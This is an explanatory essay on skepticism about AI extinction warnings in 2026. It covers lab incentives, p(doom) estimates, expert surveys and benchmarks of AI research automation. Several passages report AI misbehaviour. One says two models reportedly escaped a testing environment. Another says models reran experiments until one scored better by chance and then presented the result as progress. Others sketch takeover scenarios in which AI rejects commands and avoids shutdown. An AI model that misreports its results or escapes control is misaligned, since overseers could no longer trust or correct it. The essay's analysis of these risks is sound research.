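# Skepticism about AI extinction warnings and the incentives of the companies that issue them

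## What the warnings say and how they reached the public

An extinction warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all or nearly all humans, or permanently take control from them. Such warnings are older than the AI industry. The present ones are unusual because they come from executives and researchers at frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. Many people, including some prominent computer scientists, think the danger is imaginary, and others suspect that the warnings are marketing.

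### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human). According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit in private that they are afraid.

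Coxon argued that the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure around it, a narrower claim than the headlines suggested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he did not call the work fake. In his view, researchers see the hazard but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, so private companies end up making a decision that should not be theirs alone.

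Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, then publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. In a follow-up quoted in The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, he called the risk from present models low but said he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and people do less and less of the work.

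Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed Coxon before the resignation became public, described the feared chain of events in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). In this scenario, models start to train themselves and grow much more powerful. Some learn to reject human commands, gain control of things like drone swarms or robots, and decide that their objectives do not require humans. Ramkumar stressed that the people who describe this scenario do not necessarily call it likely.

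Commentators immediately cast Hubinger's post as either a nightmare communications gaffe or calculated fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Their reactions came weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* gives some support to the first interpretation, reporting that the warning could complicate the listing. The second is an example of the hype argument, which holds that labs issue or welcome extinction warnings because these advertise how powerful their products are. The argument predates the post. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic had suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, and Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted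 that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing". Both interpretations leave out the possibility that Hubinger simply wrote what he thought.

Coxon's post passed 110 million views within days. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million by September 13. Posts about earlier resignations over the same issue drew far fewer. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since the public had turned against data centers in the meantime. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep meeting it, whatever the evidence. A cascade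 can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view count is not evidence for or against Coxon's claims.

Planning also helped the thread spread. According to paddo, the Journal's exclusive appeared 18 minutes before the thread, and three accounts from AI-policy groups shared the thread within 15 minutes. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, describes this as opportunistic media coordination and not a mass political campaign. That seems right, since an arrangement with a newspaper shows only that Coxon wanted readers.

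By the weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined in. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him arguing that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But paddo points out that they were further apart on the remedy. Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that his proposed pacing did not mean halting training.

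### Earlier warnings

Two early warnings about AI came from men who had no AI company to promote. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design still better machines. He called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control.

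Some of today's executives also spoke up early. Newellstreet's *On AI Doom* quotes Sam Altman, the future chief executive of OpenAI, saying in 2015, the year the company began, that AI would probably finish off the world, but that there would be "great companies" first. Both sides can cite the remark, because it shows that he held the fear years before OpenAI had anything to sell and that he already saw a commercial opportunity. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) recalls that Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety with the researcher Paul Christiano in 2016. That was about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. A warning cannot have been an advertisement for a product that did not yet exist, though repeating it once the product is on the market may serve as one.

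Two documents from 2023 brought the subject into ordinary politics. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. In May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of all three labs signed this one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* names Altman, Amodei, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as signatories. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed. Skeptics can point out that the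 lab heads signed only the document that asked nothing specific of them, though a person can believe in a danger and still think a six-month pause is a poor response to it.

In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed testing environment, employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg puts the number of employees at more than 1,100, while *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) puts it at more than 1,300.

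### What the percentages cover

People in the field state their fear as p(doom), their estimated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term is ambiguous because some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains. The essay *Varieties of doom* distinguishes seven outcomes instead of giving a single figure. The mildest is a world where machines satisfy every human desire better than other people can.

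When an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Because a future can go very badly without killing everyone, 25% is the most his probability of extinction could be, not an estimate of it. It therefore doesn't show that he is more pessimistic than Hubinger, whose figure covers only the death of all humans. News reports blur the difference. Axios, for example, has described Amodei's earlier range of 10% to 25% in one article as the chance that AI could destroy humanity, and in another as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome".

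Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has since won a Nobel Prize, puts the chance of human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%, according to the writer Andrew Doyle.

| Who | Figure | Event | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | Stanciuc |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 10–20% | human extinction | thirty years | Doyle |
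| Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models | up to 20% | "p(doom)", undefined | none given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "p(doom)", undefined | none given | Axios |

Nobody measured any of this. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". (The typical respondent in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, said 5%.)

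People outside the labs interpret these numbers differently. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not know how to make it safe. Passengers think of flight risk as the share of flights that crash, and by that measure 10% is extremely high. AI researchers have no comparable record to count from, so their 10% is a degree of belief, and can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

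That explains the misunderstanding, but it does not make the estimated risk any smaller. Someone who sincerely believes a plane has a 10% chance of crashing has as much reason to stay off it as someone who calculated the same figure from crash records. But because the belief rests on so little data, new evidence should change it more readily, in either direction. Most people also can't opt out of AI the way a passenger can refuse to board a plane.

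### Who is speaking

Headlines tend to attribute these warnings to "AI insiders" or "experts", which hides large differences in what the speakers know and stand to gain. Executives such as Altman and Amodei see unreleased models, speak for their companies and have a large financial stake in the share price. If Coxon is right, they understate their fears to the press.

Lab staff see the same models but do not set the company's course, though they may also own shares. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, said he was posting in a personal capacity when he wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios considers it reckless to dismiss people with such a close view. Lambert, by contrast, finds that this closeness distorts many employees' forecasts, because they work with "a religious energy" and have lost touch with how things look from outside.

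Other warnings come from people who have left the companies. Hinton quit Google so that he could speak freely about risk. Ramkumar thinks Coxon's warning spread partly because he "no longer has skin in the game", which is nearly true. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He therefore gains nothing from a higher Anthropic valuation, though he still holds equity in OpenAI.

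Academics with no stake in a lab have the fewest conflicts of interest, but they usually have the least information, since they rarely see a model before its release. Their views on extinction range from Yampolskiy's near-certainty to flat rejection. Not every eminent doubter is an academic without a stake. Yann LeCun, who shares the "godfather of AI" label with Hinton, has "zero concerns" about extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He formerly ran AI research at Meta and now has his own AI company, AMI Labs.

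### Three separate doubts

A listener can doubt that the danger is real, that the speaker believes in it, or that the speaker has nothing to gain by talking about it. Each of these doubts can be justified when the other two are not, though people often treat them as one.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own and threaten human existence, but he thinks Hubinger and Marks are sincere. He argues that the labs could drop their riskiest agents with almost no loss of projected revenue, and that they keep developing them "outside market interest", probably because of a quasi-religious ideology.

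Critics who accuse someone of faking a belief usually want to supply a motive as well. The blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* reproduces a passage in which Newport says the labs either believe their warnings and must act on them, or "aren't really concerned" and are talking up their technology before going public. But a person can be insincere without gaining money or influence. Suppose a junior researcher privately thinks the extinction talk is nonsense but signs an open letter anyway to avoid awkwardness with colleagues. The signature is insincere, but it earns the researcher no money or influence and doesn't change how large the danger is.

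In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 extinction statement, joined a public attack on Anthropic's "safety" branding, timed to the company's stock-market listing. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, and of trying to consolidate power. The Center still believes in the danger, and its accusations of self-interest could be true even if Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings. The Daily Wire goes further and calls the Coxon episode "an op" to win favorable regulation. It finds the idea of human extinction within a few years ridiculous, but still urges readers to take the concerns seriously, whether or not the people raising them are genuine.

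LeCun shows how easily one critic can move between these positions. In October 2026 he called Amodei "completely deluded" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*), which implies that Amodei believes what he says. In November he wrote that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers" to get open models, which anyone can download and run, banned and keep control for himself (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). Anthropic says it never sought a ban. The two accusations are compatible, since people often believe what suits them, but they need different evidence. Amodei's lobbying record could show whether he wants open models banned, but not whether a superintelligence would kill anyone.

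## Why many AI experts doubt the warnings

Most experts who doubt the extinction warnings accept that AI can do serious damage. They dispute different steps in the argument that leads from today's models to human extinction. Some find the extinction scenario unconvincing. Others object to the probability estimates, to the idea that AI will soon improve itself, or to the assumption that the world would change as fast as the software. None of these objections depends on what the labs stand to gain.

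### No worked-out path to extinction

Two days after Coxon's resignation thread, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepted that people at the labs believe what they say, and thought Coxon was well placed to report this. But he saw little reason to think that people at the labs understand how the world works outside their technical field.

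Marcus argues that even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over and nobody managed to unplug them, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He says he has never seen anyone who fears that outcome explain it with any sophistication, and he thinks they know nothing about how wars work. The best attempt he knows is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he found its account of the extinction itself weak.

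Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of demand with a chess analogy. They argue that a novice playing a top chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them, and that a superintelligence would likewise find methods its victims had not thought of. The analogy supports the claim that humans would lose a contest reasonably well, but it gives less support to the claim that they would all die. A winning position in chess always ends the game, whereas killing eight billion people spread over every continent may be very hard for any intelligence.

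In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined how an AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about, though they could not rule it out. An AI would have to intend it, gain control of physical systems, keep itself running without human maintenance, and deceive people long enough to avoid being stopped. This supports Marcus's view that the last step is difficult.

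Marcus's confidence also depends a good deal on the deadline. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, and denies only that machines are trying to take over now or will be "anytime soon". His objection is therefore strong against the claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030, but much weaker against the claim that people could permanently lose control later, which would not require killing everyone. His record fits this position. According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he signed the letter calling for a pause in AI development and later declined to sign the one-sentence extinction statement. The heads of the three leading labs signed the statement but not the letter.

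### Probabilities without a track record

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting past cases or by working it out from a well-tested theory. Astronomers can do both for asteroid impacts, but forecasters of extinction by AI have neither past cases nor such a theory, so they rely on personal judgment, or what Hinton called gut feeling.

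Forecasters often prove their judgment by keeping score, but this is nearly useless for forecasts of extinction, partly because nobody would be left to do the scoring if it happened. Very different forecasts can also score well if it does not happen. A common scoring rule takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. In a century without extinction, a person who said 10% scores 0.01 and a person who said 1% scores 0.0001. Both scores look excellent beside the 0.25 of someone who said 50%, although one person put the danger ten times as high as the other.

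In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%, a figure cited in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The median among "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of forecasting on short-range questions, was 0.38%, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

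The objection does not show that the risk is zero. LeCun's "zero concerns" is also a judgment with no track record to support it. A government deciding whether to regulate AI has to act on some view of the danger, even if it never writes down a number. A spread of estimates from 0.38% to above 10% is a poor reason to act as if the risk were 0%, though it does justify ignoring the difference between one executive's 10% and another's 20%.

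### Limits of current models

LeCun has argued for years that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they do not understand the physical world and cannot plan. Even if he is right, another design might succeed, and he is trying to build one. A similar objection, which researchers can test more easily, is that language models cannot do AI research. The feared scenarios usually begin with recursive self-improvement, which a model could not start without being able to do that research.

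In September, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) took the skeptical side of this question in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect capabilities to keep rising quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the result and its performance on open-ended ones. Most evidence of rapid progress comes from the checkable tasks.

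The 2026 International AI Safety Report also supports these doubts, even though Yoshua Bengio, who led it, had taken the danger seriously enough to sign both of the 2023 documents. The report concluded in February that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Labs have since released several generations of models that this conclusion doesn't cover.

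Later tests measured research ability directly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and further computing credits. The original authors then graded the results as they would any submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

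The agents proposed directions much like those of the human authors, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times and never received an acceptance, but they responded mostly by adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half the model budget unspent. A rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a tiny sample, though, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, also already held the view it supports.

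Researchers at Epoch AI, who had no such thesis to defend, got a similar result by another method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from its main training data. They compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialized chips. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gains on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much its technique slowed training.

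Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, then presented the result as progress. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A lab gains much less from automation if it has to recheck everything its AI reports. This should not reassure people worried about losing control, because a system that misreports its own work is also harder to supervise.

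In the newest test, dated December 2, 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, tried 13 leading models on 45 research tasks (Yi and Gosai 2026, *Introducing RSI Bench*). Models start each task from a working baseline and are scored on how much of the gap to a theoretical best they close. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 29.7%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet".

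That conclusion is reasonable, but the 29.7% does not mean that the model performed 29.7% as well as a human researcher, because the theoretical best may be beyond anyone's reach. Scores are also rising fast. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model then rated it on a scale from no AI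 involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

The 26% figure has an obvious weakness, because Anthropic used its own model to grade its own model. A model that overrates its contribution would inflate the figure, although a constant bias could not easily produce a rise from under 1% in six months. The figure also measures the share of work the model does, and a lab can hand a quarter of its tasks to AI without moving a quarter faster if people remain the bottleneck on the rest.

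*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures "experimental taste", a skill closer to judgment that involves choosing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The model being tested chooses the experiments and a fixed coding agent runs them, so the model's programming ability does not affect the score. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for eight tasks and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with less than half the experimental computing power, a factor of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be slight or very large.

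The trend is more striking and harder to interpret. By this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Yet Sherburn found no break in the trend in final scores. Both can be true if extra experiments bring smaller and smaller gains, because a model that ends up only slightly ahead may then have saved an enormous amount of computing. Whether that counts as an acceleration depends on whether a lab is short of computing power or ideas. TasteVal also gives the model its research problem, as Kirgis and colleagues did with their agents, so neither test shows whether a model can choose a good one.

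Models do worse at judging proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time.

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up work inside a lab, and that measuring this requires evidence from within. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the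 current acceleration to AI assistance. These estimates imply that the pace without AI assistance would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

The estimate is uncertain. Depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 times when the team included models from other labs. Worse, Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

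People have drawn opposite conclusions from the gaps. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that the report came out about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who considers extinction likely if self-improvement comes this quickly, infers that the hidden case must be stronger than the public one. Outsiders cannot check either reading, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

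There are still some reasons to trust METR here. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR has also criticized Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report arguing that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

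Skeptics who rely on the failed research papers also overlook that an agent that cannot produce a publishable paper alone can still save a researcher half a day. In a small pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a training script run faster with the help of either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. OpenAI's agents have similarly mixed results. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involved in running models efficiently. OpenAI says humans are "still central to AI development".

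AI already contributes to building better AI, probably noticeably and possibly a lot, though people still choose the direction and check the results. The claim that there is no sign of recursive self-improvement is therefore out of date. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. A few months of data is weak support for that forecast, especially when the open-ended part of the work has improved least. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, even though the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

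### Physical and institutional bottlenecks

Suppose that the labs do get a superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues still expect the speed of human and organizational change to set the pace at which society transforms. They use medicine as an example. AI may find drug candidates very quickly, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks, so cures would not arrive at the speed of discovery. (They want institutions to work on faster trials too, and do not treat the delay as a reason to relax.)

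Narayanan and Kapoor had made the argument at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a new species. They argue that in fields where mistakes can kill people, AI comes into use decades after its invention. Slow adoption gives people time to notice and correct failures.

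The argument about institutional delays is persuasive for hospitals but much less so for extinction, because these delays restrain only those who need permission. A company that wants to sell a medical device has to satisfy a regulator, but a system that had escaped control could act without approval, as could a criminal using AI. The research that might produce such a system also takes place inside a few companies that are eager to adopt their own tools. METR found no obvious bottleneck there that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

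AI depends on power stations, which need fuel and repairs, and on chip factories, which need thousands of suppliers. At present, all of these need human workers, so an AI that killed everyone in 2027 would soon lose its electricity. This dependence makes sudden extinction in the near future less likely, provided the AI tries to preserve itself and plans competently. It will protect people less as robots take over more physical work, and it does little to prevent a gradual loss of control in which people keep maintaining the machines.

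Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience to AI failures the most neglected defense and want it to be central, alongside work on alignment. They do not claim that bottlenecks make AI safe. Someone who took both them and Hubinger seriously would want to fund both resilience and alignment work, so the two sides disagree less about what to do than about extinction.

### Present harms

Marcus argues in his post's subtitle that AI is "already causing harms" and that constant attention to the end of the world has made things worse. He thinks fraud, discrimination and disinformation deserve more attention than extinction because they are certain to be hurting people now, while extinction is speculative. He also believes that a decade of extinction talk has made the frontier labs richer and more powerful. Researchers have run experiments on a separate question, whether such talk draws attention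 away from present harms.

Even if the argument about priorities is right, it is not evidence about whether the danger is real. It also relies on a trade-off that may not exist in every case, because some measures, such as independent testing of models before release, could reduce both present harms and the risk of extinction. Where money or political time is scarce, the choice again depends on how likely extinction is. A 10% chance of everyone dying within a decade would outweigh almost any present harm, while a one-in-a-million chance might not.

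Experts' rankings of AI risks do not fully support either side. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the panel rated 24 risks. The five it rated most severe for the next five years included false information, which is already a problem, and AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which are closer to what the labs warn about.

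### What surveys of experts found

In the most widely quoted survey, the research group AI Impacts collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. It asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other versions of the question specified a failure to control AI or a limit of 100 years. The median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the version, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

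A University College London survey of more than 4,200 AI researchers seems to contradict the extinction warnings. *Nature* reported in April 2026 that only about 3% named extinction as their top worry.

| Survey | Respondents | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | probability of extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 38–51% said at least 10% |
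| University College London | more than 4,200 AI researchers | top worry about AI | about 3% named extinction |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts | probability of a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths, within five years | above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Severin Field, 2025 | 111 AI professionals | whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |

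The first two results are compatible. If 38 out of 100 researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and 3 of the 100 name it as their top worry, then at least 35 consider extinction at least 10% likely but worry more about something else. A researcher may name disinformation, for example, because they think it is certain to do damage this year, while extinction has a 10% chance of happening late in the century. Someone who puts extinction at 1% may also rank it first because it would be so much worse than anything else.

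How researchers rank a risk therefore doesn't show how probable they think it is, or vice versa. Headlines that use the 3% to show that researchers dismiss the danger are wrong. (This 3% is a share of people, unlike the 3% from the forecasting tournament, which was a probability.) But the low ranking is a reason for caution about quoting the 10% figures. If 35 in 100 researchers really believed in a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying, we would expect more of them to put it at the top of the list. Some probably wrote down a round number for a question they had hardly considered.

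Question wording strongly affects the answers in surveys of this kind. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, which is nearly the same achievement, the date moved to 2116. The extinction question also covers "disempowerment", so a respondent who expects humans to survive under the rule of machines, or of a few people who own them, could give a high number.

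Critics have also attacked the response rates. In the 2022 wave, AI Impacts contacted about 4,300 researchers and 738 replied, but because it gave people different subsets of questions, each version of the extinction question got only about 150 to 160 answers. The 2023 wave was much larger, but only about 15% of those contacted took part. If the other 85% all put the risk below 10%, the share of researchers giving at least 10% would fall from 38% to about 6%; if they all put it at 10% or more, the share would rise to 91%. Both extremes are very unlikely, and AI Impacts kept hints about the subject out of its invitations so that worried researchers would not be more likely to respond. Still, the survey is better evidence that a substantial minority takes the risk seriously than it is for any exact percentage.

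The Delphi study's definition of "catastrophe" falls far short of extinction. More than a million deaths (roughly one person in 8,000) or more than $100 billion in financial losses would qualify. The panel put the chance of such a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% by 2030 if organizations and governments carry on as they are. Saeri and colleagues say these numbers summarize belief and are not calibrated frequencies. That caution seems warranted. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap, which lowers the total, but it seems doubtful that many panelists expect anything close to this. People may assign a sizable probability to each danger when they consider it alone.

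Severin Field's 2025 study examined why experts disagree. The 111 respondents tended to see AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown. This idea is a basic step in the argument for extinction, and the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Worried researchers can take that as a sign that skeptics do not know the arguments, although some do, including Marcus, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in detail. The correlation also does not show that learning the arguments would change anyone's mind, because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it.

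Doubt about the companies is separate from doubt about their warnings. In September 2023, Axios, Generation Lab and Syracuse University surveyed 213 computer science professors at leading American universities. Only about one in five said that AI would definitely stay under human control, and only a handful trusted the private sector to regulate itself. Many of them evidently shared some of the executives' fears but did not trust the executives to address them.

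## How a warning could raise money and sell products

According to the hype argument, when a lab announces that its technology could be catastrophic, listeners infer that it must be extremely powerful. Investors, customers and potential recruits value powerful technology, so the lab gains money and talent. This could happen without anyone lying, and whether or not the danger is real.

### From danger to money

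People easily infer that a dangerous AI must be a powerful one. The communication professor Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilization "can surely handle some work emails". But many dangerous things are useless, and the scenario people fear most involves an AI that disregards its instructions, which a business shopping for software would normally call a defect. The warning works as an advertisement only if listeners are impressed by the power, assume that someone will fix the disobedience in time, and believe the lab. People who regard extinction warnings as a sales trick will learn little about the product from them, so the trick should work less well as more people suspect it.

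It is also odd for a company to advertise that its product might kill the buyer. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls such publicity "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. For an investor, though, extinction differs from a burning truck, because the fires would bring Ford lawsuits and lost sales, while extinction would leave no one to bring a lawsuit and would make every other investment worthless too.

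Suppose an investor can buy either a government bond that will pay $104 in a year or shares in a lab that they expect to be worth $130 by then. If a warning convinces them that there is a 10% chance of extinction within the year, the expected payoffs fall to $93.60 and $117, but the payoff from the shares is still 25% higher. If the warning also persuades them that the technology is more powerful than they had thought, so that they expect the shares to be worth $140 if humanity survives, the lab gains from the warning.

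The risk of a government ban can easily erase that gain. If the same warning creates a 20% chance of a ban that would cut the shares to $50, their expected value, assuming the world survives, is 0.8 × $140 + 0.2 × $50, or $122, which is less than the original $130. An extinction warning therefore attracts investors only if they believe the technology is powerful and do not expect governments to respond forcefully to the danger.

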